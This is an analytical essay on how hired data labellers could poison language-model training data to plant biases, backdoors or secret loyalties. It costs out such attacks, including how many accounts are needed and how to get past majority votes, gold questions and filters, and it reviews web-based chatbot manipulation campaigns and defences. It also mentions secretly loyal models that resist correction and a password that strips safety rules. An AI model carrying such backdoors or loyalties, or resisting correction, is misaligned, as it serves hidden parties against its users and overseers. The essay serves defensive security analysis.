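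## What an attacker would need, and what it would cost

Whether paid labelling would suit an attacker depends on what they want a model to do. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be a systematic bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's goals in many situations, without a trigger, and hide this. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough to scheme in this way but may be soon.

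Banerjee and Aarne worry least about systematic bias because testers can find it by asking a model many political questions. This is probably right for their main example, a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party on every subject, but testers could easily miss a slant on one obscure border dispute. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that removing a bias is harder than finding it. Developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

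Backdoors worry them more because ordinary tests may never trigger one. One of their examples is a coding model that adds security weaknesses only when it recognises US government software. They think states have little reason to sabotage models yet, but expect this to change if AI becomes essential to developing weapons.

### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because they have money, skilled hackers and a record of attacking industrial control systems. The diplomatic consequences of getting caught are the main restraint on them. Insiders are moderately likely to attack because they already have access, though the threat of prison deters many. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, and expect them to stick to crude attacks on public datasets. AI systems that have developed their own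 goals may also become a threat as models grow more capable.

They leave out criminals because changing a model earns less than theft or ransomware. Paid labelling changes this slightly, since the vendor pays the labeller whether or not the attack works. But a criminal could earn the same wages by doing the job honestly, so the pay is no reason to tamper with the data.

Forethought focuses mainly on attacks that would help someone seize power. It thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought also describes a password that removes a model's safety rules for anyone who knows it. An insider could use the password to get the model's help in planting a secret loyalty.

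Forethought suspects that AI companies cannot yet reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with an altered copy. If so, an attacker with the right access would not need to tamper with the training data. Labellers would then be a minor concern, because they have no access to the systems that run the model.

### Whether a hired labeller is an insider

Banerjee and Aarne state that attackers need insider access to poison post-training data, such as demonstrations and preference comparisons, because most of it comes from private sources. In a footnote, they make an exception for ordinary users, who could get a chatbot to give slanted answers and then rate those answers highly. The developer might then train on the ratings.

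Paid labellers are a more important exception. Banerjee and Aarne define insiders as employees with legitimate access to a company's systems. A labeller is usually a contractor for a different company, and the developer may not know their name, yet labellers submit post-training data every working day. The claim is therefore true only if "insider" includes anyone a vendor allows to contribute, in which case an attacker could become an insider by successfully applying for a labelling job.

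However, a labeller has far less power than the insider Banerjee and Aarne consider. An employee might be able to study the developer's data filters and write false examples to get past them, but a labeller normally can't see the filters.

Banerjee and Aarne treat vendors as a possible source of poisoned data and recommend extra scrutiny for data bought from companies such as Scale AI. The essay *Secretly loyal AIs* also lists compromised human feedback among the ways to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully than web text, because developers expect attacks from the public web and may underestimate those from inside. They offer no measurements to support this, but if they are right, false text from a labeller might face fewer filters than the same text on a website.

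### The price of 5% of the comparisons

Such an attack might require little money. Suppose a developer orders 100,000 preference comparisons, each done by one labeller in five minutes, and the vendor pays labellers $30 an hour. The whole order takes 8,333 hours and costs $250,000 in pay. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, falsifying 5% of the results put a backdoor into a finished model. To falsify that share of this order, an attacker would have to do 5,000 comparisons, which would take about 417 hours, and the vendor would pay the attacker $12,500.

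If the vendor gives each comparison to three labellers and accepts the majority answer, the attacker needs at least two of the three votes to decide a result. Let p be the attacker's share of all the labels. With random assignment, the chance of getting exactly two votes is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of getting all three is p³. Added together, these give

share of results the attacker decides = 3p² − 2p³

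To decide 5% of the results, the attacker has to supply about 13.5% of the labels. With only 5% of the labels, the attacker would decide less than 1% of the results. The table assumes each account works 80 hours, or two full-time weeks.

| | One labeller per comparison | Three labellers, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the order | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Attacker's share of the labels | 5% | 13.5% |
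| Attacker's working time | 417 hours | 3,375 hours |
| Pay the attacker receives | $12,500 | About $101,000 |
| Accounts needed | 6 | 43 |

Majority voting would cost the developer another $500,000 in pay and multiply the attacker's work by about eight.

The calculation assumes that the vendor assigns tasks at random, that the attackers all give the same false answers, and that honest labellers never make mistakes. Attackers who could arrange to work on the same tasks would need only two votes on each of 5,000 comparisons, which would take 833 hours. Honest mistakes would also help attackers, because they would often supply the second false vote. If honest labellers independently chose the worse answer 17% of the time, as the agreement rate for research reports implies, the majority would already be wrong on about 8% of comparisons. The attackers could make another 5% wrong with about 6%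 of the labels, or roughly 1,600 hours' work.

The calculation also leaves out detection, which is a serious weakness. In the 43-account attack, an account that lied every time would be outvoted on about 75% of its comparisons, because the other two labellers would be honest. An honest labeller would be outvoted on only about 2%. A vendor that recorded who disagreed with the majority could notice the difference within a day. The attackers could hide better by lying only about one agreed subject, such as a particular country, but they would then corrupt only the results on that subject.

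### Costs the calculation leaves out

The attackers would earn the $101,000 rather than spend it. They would first need 43 people who can get hired, or enough false identities to make a smaller group look like 43. If each application had the 1–2% chance of success that Mercor claims, filling 43 places would take 2,150 to 4,300 applications. Renting accounts would avoid some of this work, but one Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that the owner of his account took half the pay. On those terms, the attackers would keep about $50,000.

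Skilled people are harder to find than accounts. A specialist who can pass a test in chemistry or law could probably earn more elsewhere, and has to produce work good enough to stay on the project. A government could order its own scientists to do the labelling, but would lose their normal work. It would also need someone to coordinate the false answers, and each additional person involved would make a leak more likely.

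The attackers also seldom know which developer they are working for. Suppose only one project in five serves the developer they want to influence, and that developer uses half the data it buys. They would have to do ten times as much work on average, or 33,750 hours. The same 43 people could do this in about 20 weeks of full-time work and would earn about $1 million. But false answers on the other projects would expose them to detection without advancing their plan, and any project might end within days.

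Finally, the attackers get no report on the result. They could try a secret trigger on the released model, but if it failed, they would not know whether a reviewer had removed their examples or later training had weakened the effect. They would find it even harder to judge whether they had caused a bias. They would therefore learn little from a failed attempt about how to improve the next one.

### Bias, backdoors and sabotage compared

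The work required depends heavily on the goal. For a narrow bias and for general sabotage, the table uses the pay and times above and assumes one labeller per comparison. For the backdoor, it uses 90 written demonstrations, the upper end of what worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and assumes each takes two hours. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Aim | Attacker's work | Chance of success | Chance of discovery |
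|---|---|---|---|
| Bias on a subject that makes up 1% of the comparisons | 50 hours, to falsify 600 of 1,000 | Moderate, if the attackers get those tasks and the developer trains the model on that subject | Low, unless someone tests that subject |
| Backdoor planted through demonstrations | 180 hours | Moderate, but later training may weaken it | Low from testing the model, higher if a reviewer notices the repeated trigger |
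| General sabotage | 4,167 hours, to falsify half of all comparisons | Low | High, because ordinary benchmarks would show the damage |

The narrow bias takes the least work, but only if the attackers can get most of the tasks on their subject. On a prominent subject, they would have to outweigh far more honest data, and many more people would notice the result. The 5% attack in the earlier calculation also assumes that labellers can add a trigger to the questions.

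A secret loyalty would probably need more data than a backdoor. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that the hard part is making a model pursue someone's interests as a goal, although the author is tentative about how much extra data this would take. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that later training might remove the loyalty unless the attacker also taught the model to resist correction. Someone who planted a loyalty nine months into a year of training would need it to survive the last three months, and a labeller has little chance of arranging that.

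The same essay predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can do most AI research, then use one inside the company to plant the loyalty. Its greatest concerns are company leaders and states with covert insiders. Forethought thinks that testing a model's answers could probably expose a secret loyalty today. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train open-weight models (models anyone can download) to have loyalties that escape such tests. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists the feasibility of several attacks as a subject for research.

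### The Pravda network and the question of motive

A cheap attack is a threat only if someone wants to carry it out. The evidence that states want to influence chatbots comes mainly from the open web. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a multilingual model, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network republishes material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

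The evidence that the network is aimed at chatbots is indirect. The American Sunlight Project explains in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so unpleasant for people to use that machines seemed to be the intended readers. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". The researchers behind the theory write only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A network built to win search traffic, or to impress its funders with a large output, might look much the same.

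Leaked files from another Russian organisation are stronger evidence of intent. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. According to a plan for Germany, operators had created 200,000 web pages, and the goal was "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. European officials and researchers consider the files genuine, according to a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg article. Bloomberg also used internet address records to confirm that 42 sites shown in screenshots had existed.

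Even genuine plans can exaggerate what an agency has achieved. One leaked proposal was for a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, where Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won the election decisively despite Russian efforts to spread false stories about him. The files do show that people working for the Russian state think it is worth paying to target chatbots. But the plans Baker and Bengani describe use websites, so they are only weak evidence of interest in labelling.

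### How well publishing for chatbots works

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network has had much effect. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticises that report for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers towards the 33% even though they had flagged the claims as disinformation.

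Working from Britain and Switzerland, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, including five from NewsGuard. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to Pravda sites, but only four of these used the sites to support disinformation. Almost all the references came in answers to narrow questions that reliable news outlets had not covered. They conclude that such gaps, called data voids, explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does.

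The test does not support such a strong conclusion about motive. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots cheaply would publish on those neglected subjects, and the researchers note that people can create data voids deliberately. The test is better evidence that ordinary users rarely see the network's claims, though the researchers ran it on a single day and used only English prompts.

Larger studies find more Russian material but only a small role for the Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions.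 The share of answers citing hostile-state sources also did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the citations more to how assistants choose sources than to a coordinated campaign.

In a smaller test, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in response to two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. The network's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but was averaging about 100 a day by June 2026. The reason for the fall is unknown.

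Results differ greatly when researchers test only neglected subjects. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The figure combines both kinds of claim, and the questions were not typical of what people ask. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied survey results, search statistics and other estimates, so an error in any of them would affect the total.

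Most of these tests also cannot separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching the web. A website may influence an answer only until the chatbot's search tool stops using it. A bias planted by labellers would be part of the model and could appear even without a search. The disputed figures therefore show how well publishing works, but are little help in judging how well labelling would work.

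### Why a state might choose another route

Governments already pay openly to influence chatbots through the web. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a $46.5 million Israeli contract with Clock Tower X, a firm run by the American political consultant Brad Parscale. His initial agreement promised websites that would produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* reports that Parscale confirmed he was trying to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and pointed out that he had disclosed the work in his filings under the US law on foreign agents.

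The contract is worth about 460 times the pay in the 43-account example, but it also covers ordinary search engine campaigns, so its value is not the price of changing a chatbot's answers. It still shows that a low price may not be a government's main concern. Israel chose a method that needs no false identities and is legal in the United States when the agent registers.

A second Israeli-funded project shows how easily a government can produce such material. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, run by the advertising firm Piro. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month. A detection tool classified all three articles tested as AI-written, apart from their bibliographies, and the site includes a file that helps language models read it. Piro's co-founder describes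 a method, a commercial version of filling a data void, of finding subjects on which a client's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing" online and then adding material.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker without a website could get text into training data by posting it on other people's pages through public discussion forms. Developers discard much of what they collect, so the paper also presents a way to estimate how much of the planted text would remain.

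| Route | What the attacker could influence | How they could check the result | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labelling | Part of one vendor's data | Question the model after release | Finding and coordinating people; losing accounts |
| Open web | Any model or chatbot that uses the pages | Question a chatbot that searches the web | Writing and hosting the material; blocked sites |
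| Bribed employee | Possibly the data, the filters or the model itself | Test the model before release | The bribe; prosecution and diplomatic damage |

For political influence, publishing on the web has a clear advantage over placing labellers. A single page can reach several developers' models, and its writers can question a chatbot, see whether it used the page and revise the text. If publishing on a neglected subject works anywhere near as often as the Global Disinformation Index suggests, an attacker has little reason to spend months placing labellers to slant models' answers on the same subject.

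A government that wanted a backdoor in a particular model would find an employee more useful. There is no reliable price for such a bribe, but even $5 million would be only about a ninth of the Clock Tower X contract. The right employee could choose the developer, alter the data after review and confirm that the backdoor worked. However, the employee might report the offer or confess later. States that are good at hacking could avoid that risk by breaking into the developer or vendor.

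These advantages make labelling an unlikely first choice for most states, but it becomes more attractive when the web route fails. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how its developers excluded Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data, which the paper says had not been done before, to its authors' knowledge. Such filters cannot stop a labeller, whose work arrives in a batch the developer has paid for. Getting caught may also have milder consequences, because a vendor that finds a false answer will usually close the account without learning who was behind it.

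Attacking through labelling would suit a state best if it already had people doing the work, as North Korea reportedly did at Mercor, or if it wanted to influence a specialised field with few qualified labellers. In the first case, most of the effort and expense of getting in would be behind it, and in the second, it would need to place only a handful of people. The state would still have to go months without knowing whether any of its false answers had reached the model.

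## How well the available checks work

A labeller's false answer has to pass several checks before it can change a model. The vendor checks who the labeller is, tests some of their answers and compares others with colleagues' answers. The developer may then filter the data and question the finished model. These checks are fairly good at stopping careless workers and mass fraud, but weaker against a qualified person who lies rarely and only about one subject.

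### Identity and location

Identity checks mainly stop people who apply under false names. GitLab found that a North Korean team had a success rate of just over 40% on networking sites. At that rate, five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one verified account. A stricter check that let through only 4% would reduce the chance to 18%. But the team had at least 135 identities, and about five would still pass.

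Fraud against these systems is common. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Several US states used the company's face recognition service to verify benefit claimants. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man also verified fake driving licences through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure includes only attempts that ID.me detected, so it can't be used to estimate how many the company missed.

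Location checks may be harder to beat than identity checks. GitLab found messages in which two North Korean workers who were recruiting helpers abroad cared more about getting past location controls than about finding people to lend them an identity. GitLab concludes that technical controls may now be the bigger obstacle, though the evidence is a single conversation. Neither kind of check would stop someone who applied under their own name from their own home.

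### Gold questions

A labeller who answers falsely on a random 2% of tasks, and otherwise makes no mistakes, has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of answering 50 gold questions without an error. The vendor would need 149 gold questions for a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer.

If one task in ten is a gold question and each task takes five minutes, a labeller sees 50 gold questions in about 42 hours and 149 in about 124 hours. Many projects end sooner. After 42 hours, the labeller would have given about nine false answers in the 450 real tasks.

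Honest labellers make mistakes too, so a vendor cannot dismiss everyone who misses one gold question. The table compares honest labellers, who get 2% of tasks wrong by accident, with dishonest ones, who give enough false answers to raise their error rate to 4%.

| Missed gold questions, out of 50, that lead to dismissal | Honest labellers dismissed | Dishonest labellers dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 64% | 87% |
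| 2 or more | 26% | 60% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 14% |

A rule lenient enough to keep nearly all the honest labellers would therefore also keep most of the dishonest ones.

Gold questions won't catch a labeller who lies only about a border dispute if none of the questions cover it, however many the vendor asks. The vendor could add questions about the dispute, but the "correct" answers might then be the opinions of whoever wrote them. Dismissing labellers who disagreed would slant the data in another direction. Gold questions also don't suit demonstrations, which rarely have a single correct answer.

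### Agreement between labellers

A vendor that gives the same comparisons to several people can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing the right answers. Let p be the probability that a labeller picks the better of two answers, and let e = 2p − 1. Someone who guesses has an e of 0, and someone who is always right has an e of 1. If labellers 1 and 2 judge independently and agree on a share a₁₂ of their tasks, then

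2a₁₂ − 1 = e₁e₂

Three labellers give three equations of this kind, which is enough to find each person's reliability:

e₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, suppose two labellers agree with each other 71.4% of the time, as the experts who compared research reports did, but each agrees with a third labeller only 67.1% of the time. The formula gives the first two an accuracy of 83% and the third 76%. A labeller as skilled as the first two who reversed one choice in ten would be expected to get the same 76%.

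The method fails badly when labellers work together. Suppose two accomplices, each 76% accurate, always give identical answers, and each agrees with an honest labeller 67.1% of the time. The formula puts the accomplices' accuracy at 100% and the honest labeller's at 67%. A vendor that trusted these estimates would give more weight to the accomplices and might dismiss the honest labeller.

The method can handle independent liars only while they are in the minority. The formula gives only the square of e, so it cannot distinguish a group that is usually right from one that is wrong just as often, and the vendor has to assume that most labellers are honest. A few gold questions could show which group is right, if they covered the subject in dispute.

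### Expert review

Review works best against falsehoods that a competent person would recognise. In the fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 90 written examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If reviewers rejected 80% of an attacker's false examples, the attacker would have to write 450 to get 90 accepted, and the 360 rejections would probably get the people involved removed. If reviewers rejected only 10%, about 100 examples would be enough, and almost nobody would look suspicious.

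A second reviewer can help a great deal. If two reviewers each caught 80% of false items and their mistakes were unrelated, 4% of false items would get past both. However, two chemists who had learned the same mistaken fact would both miss an item that repeated it. Vendors would also have the most trouble finding a second reviewer in fields with the fewest specialists.

Some correctly labelled examples can still harm a model, leaving a reviewer nothing to correct. NIST describes this kind of attack, called clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. These attacks usually need more examples than attacks that use false labels. Researchers have tested them mostly on image and malware classifiers, so the results are weaker evidence about written demonstrations.

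### Records linking each item to a labeller

Provenance records show where each item came from and who has changed it. The most detailed official advice on them is in *AI Data Security* (2025). The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, wrote it with the FBI, the US cyber security agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

The agencies recommend a ledger that lets people add entries but not change existing ones. The original data carries a digital signature, a code that confirms who approved a file and reveals later changes. Anyone who revises the data signs the new version. The NSA specifically includes RLHF data in its recommendations. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data.

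Such a system should catch a manager or hacker who reverses preference comparisons after review, which is the worst thing an intruder at a vendor such as Mercor might do. It would not catch a labeller who lies, because the signature would correctly show that the labeller had submitted the false label.

The records become useful again once someone discovers a dishonest labeller. Suppose a vendor finds that an account which wrote 20 of a developer's 20,000 demonstrations belonged to a person using a false identity. If the records show which account wrote each demonstration, the developer can find and remove those 20. Otherwise, it has to discard everything the vendor supplied or keep the suspect items. The records could identify each labeller by a code number, so the developer would not need to know who the person was.

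Tracing can also start from the model. NIST describes "poison forensics", a technique for tracing an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. If several of those examples came from the same few accounts, the vendor could investigate those accounts. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as an open question whether developers can reliably find the examples behind a known backdoor.

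### Searching for coordinated accounts

Accounts that look harmless separately may share details. Biometric Update reports that the fraud detection company Pindrop compared one confirmed fraudulent applicant with earlier ones and found 23 more who looked suspicious. Recruiters had not noticed the connections when they read the résumés. Pindrop did not report how many of the 23 were fraudulent.

This search is well suited to finding one person who controls 40 accounts. It would be much less effective against 40 people with their own passports, computers and careers, because they might have nothing in common except their instructions.

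The vendor could instead look for those people by checking for pairs of labellers whose answers match. Suppose honest labellers agree on 71.4% of comparisons and all the comparisons are equally hard. Two honest labellers would then have about a 1 in 840 chance of agreeing on all 20 comparisons they shared. But 1,000 labellers form 499,500 pairs, so about 590 honest pairs would match on all 20 by chance. With 40 shared comparisons, the expected number falls below one, and perfect agreement would be a strong warning sign.

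Agreement between two labellers is hard to measure because most pairs share very few tasks. If 100,000 comparisons each go to three of 1,000 labellers at random, each labeller judges about 300, and any two share fewer than one on average. A vendor would have to give everyone a common set of tasks covering the subjects an attacker might choose. Even then, high agreement could mean that two people had used the same chatbot.

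### Filtering the data

Most filters look for items that differ from the rest. According to NIST, they work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is small and subtle. Another method, developed for spam filters, adds one item at a time to the training set and rejects it if the model becomes less accurate. Retraining a large language model for every item would be far too expensive, and the method could miss a backdoor, which may not reduce accuracy in ordinary use.

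NIST cites work showing that a filter cannot, even in theory, distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without some assumption about how the attack works. For example, a labeller who consistently recommends one software library might be planting a weakness or might think that library is the best.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter for web text would have to be, using the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. They estimate that the 250 documents that backdoored much smaller models contained about 287,000 tokens. An attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens for that many to get past the filter, but this is only 0.00029% of the training data.

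Filtering looks more promising for labelled data, because labellers cannot increase their output so easily. A filter that caught only 90% of corrupted demonstrations would raise the number an attacker needed from 90 to 900. If each labeller wrote 20 demonstrations, the attacker would need 45 labellers instead of five.

False alarms are also easier to handle in a small dataset. Suppose 90 of 20,000 demonstrations are corrupt, and the filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 1,080 demonstrations, 81 of them corrupt. A developer could have people read all of these, but not 5% of the web.

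Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters by secretly adding examples that the filters should catch. This works like a gold question and has the same weakness, because it shows only whether the filter detects the kinds of attack its designers thought of. Recent work has found that filtering alone is not sufficient.

### Training methods that tolerate false data

Developers can also try to limit the damage from items that pass the filter. Ordinary training already tolerates some false comparisons, and Rando and Tramèr had to falsify 5% of the comparisons to plant a general backdoor in a finished model. Training methods designed to withstand wrong labels do not always add much protection. One of them, a version of DPO, barely reduced the effect of Fu and colleagues' attack.

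Some methods in NIST's taxonomy come with a mathematical guarantee. One divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of the models. A developer could apply this to reward models by keeping all of each labeller's work in the same part, so that each labeller could influence only one model. Suppose 101 reward models vote, 80 for answer A and 21 for answer B. At least 30 votes would have to change before B could win, so 29 hostile labellers could not reverse the result.

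With this protection, each reward model would learn from only about ten people if 1,000 labellers supplied the data, so its scores might be poor. The protection would also be weak when the vote is close, which is likely on disputed subjects. NIST notes that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change a model, also limits the effect of a poisoned record. However, it may make the model less accurate, and 50 people who tell the same lie could still have a larger combined effect because they would provide many records.

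Attacks on a narrow subject are the hardest to prevent. NIST describes them as attacks on a subpopulation, all the examples that share some feature, and cites a proof that defences against them have limits. These attacks require few false examples, and the number grows with the size of the subpopulation, so someone who targeted a dispute that made up 1% of the data would need far fewer than someone who targeted the whole model.

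### Tests of the finished model

Broad political bias appears in many ordinary answers, so testers can find it by asking enough questions. Suppose a model used to favour country A in half of its answers about a dispute, and a new version does so in 65%. Over 200 questions, the number of favourable answers would rise from about 100 to 130. Chance alone would usually change that number by no more than 14.

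To find a backdoor, testers may have to guess its trigger. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, they could try every word, but there are 2.5 billion two-word phrases and 125 trillion three-word phrases. They would also have to combine the trigger with the right kind of request, since a trigger for insecure code may do nothing when the user asks for a poem. Still, a common phrase such as "What do you think?" might turn up in ordinary tests.

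Banerjee and Aarne write that OpenAI and Anthropic have started to build tests for political bias, and they mention a US State Department test for narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. These tests measure whether a model's answers to political questions lean to one side, so the results depend on which subjects the questions cover and what the testers count as neutral.

Testers who can inspect a model's internal workings have a better chance of finding a backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne think such inspection can often detect one that questioning the model misses. They recommend running both kinds of test throughout training, which would also help a developer identify which batch of data caused a change. NIST is more cautious. Many older methods assume a fixed trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and would struggle with a trigger based on meaning. One method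 requires training thousands of other models for comparison.

A developer might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Forethought proposes planting ten known triggers in a model and training it to ignore them, in the hope that it will also learn to ignore the unknown one. This is still a research idea, but it would let the developer act after the attacker can no longer change the data.

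### Official guidance and what is binding

Both US documents are advisory. NIST calls its taxonomy voluntary guidance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged to review" the joint advice on data security. That advice is mainly for organisations that use AI, although some of it applies to developers.

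NIST recognises that developers may collect data for fine-tuning and RLHF from many people. The defences it discusses for generative models include verifying downloads, filtering data, searching the model for backdoors and designing applications without fully trusting the model. These could reduce the harm a hostile labeller does, but none helps a vendor decide which labellers to hire.

The NSA addresses the problem more directly by advising data buyers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data is free from "known" compromised material. A vendor that had never looked for any could honestly sign this. A buyer could make the requirement binding by putting it in the contract, and the certificate would be more useful if the contract also specified how the vendor must check. The agencies accept that they cannot yet prescribe precise filtering methods and call filtering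 a "best-effort endeavor".

Some of the agencies' advice would do little against hostile labellers. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poisoned data, but this gave almost no protection against backdoors in Souly and colleagues' tests. They also suggest that an abrupt change in a model is more likely to be an attack than a gradual one, but labellers' work usually reaches users in a new version of a model, when many things change at once.

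Executive Order 14179, a mandatory rule the agencies cite, requires US government bodies to develop AI systems free from ideological bias. This could give them a reason to test for planted bias, but the passage the agencies quote includes no instructions for vendors on checking labellers.

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to do more, mostly through voluntary measures. They propose security standards with three levels. The lowest would defend against teams of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the next against about 100 people with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion. An attack with 43 labellers would fall between the two lower levels by headcount.

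They also propose exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI developers. They base the idea on a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure, and exposed serious weaknesses. Intelligence staff would try to break into AI developers' systems, while private security firms would try to poison models in a separate test environment. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

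These exercises would be more useful for judging the risk from labellers if some of the testers applied for jobs at a vendor. With the developer's permission, they could submit false items, marked so that they can be traced, and count how many reached the training set. The developer could then remove them before training. This would measure how well the hiring checks, review and filters worked together, which testing each part separately cannot do.

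Their last relevant proposal is a centre where developers and security agencies would share information about attacks. It would need legal protection, because competition law may discourage rival companies from exchanging details of data poisoning. The proposed members are AI developers, data centre operators and government agencies. The list omits labelling vendors, though they would often be the first to see the same false applicants at several companies.

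Outsiders know little about how developers check their vendors. Forethought, for example, only suspects that developers rely on testing finished models and don't keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. The NSA would like developers to describe their filters and publish evidence that the filters work. If vendors published similar figures, such as the share of test items that reviewers caught, customers could compare vendors.

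### The price of stricter vetting

Money is probably not the main obstacle to thorough background investigations. If each one cost $300, checking 30,000 labellers would cost $9 million, about what Mercor paid its contractors every six days in October 2025. Delay could be a bigger problem, because developers often change their orders within weeks. A vendor could let people start immediately and hold back their work until the investigation ended, but the developer would still have to wait for its data.

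Restrictions by nationality are quick and cheap, but they are poor at finding people who lie about their nationality. Serbia was the most common location given for the false identities in GitLab's records, and ten other countries were also used, including Poland, Indonesia and the Philippines. Blocking all 11 would exclude many honest people, and the team could still invent applicants from somewhere else.

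Such restrictions can also create the bias they are meant to prevent. If a vendor excluded everyone from country A, people from country B might write most of the answers about a dispute between the two. The developer would also lose native speakers who could notice a false translation or an insulting phrase. The NSA asks for training data that represents the whole of a subject, which is harder to get from a workforce drawn from a few trusted countries. Asking labellers about their political loyalties would have a similar effect if it deterred people with unpopular opinions from applying.

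Stricter checks also mean that vendors hold more sensitive data. One North Korean worker in GitLab's investigation had personnel files on almost 8,000 employees of an American hospitality company, including their identity document numbers. GitLab suspects that he stole or bought the files. A vendor that stores passports, addresses and face scans has what a false applicant needs, and the breach at Mercor showed that vendors can lose their data.

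One remedy is to delete the documents once someone has passed and keep only the result, though this would make it harder to find coordinated accounts. Pindrop, for example, found its 23 suspicious applicants by comparing a new fraud with old records. A vendor might instead keep only what it needs to recognise a repeated document or phone number, and delete the rest after a fixed period.

Vendors could reduce most of these costs by concentrating the strictest checks on the people with the most influence. A project manager can choose the workforce, and the author of a rubric can affect thousands of scores. If these people and the reviewers made up 5% of 30,000 labellers and staff, investigating them at $300 each would cost $450,000, instead of $9 million for everyone. People on small specialist projects would need the same checks, because six of them might supply most of the answers on a subject.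 Everyone else could start quickly, provided no single person's work had much influence on the training data.
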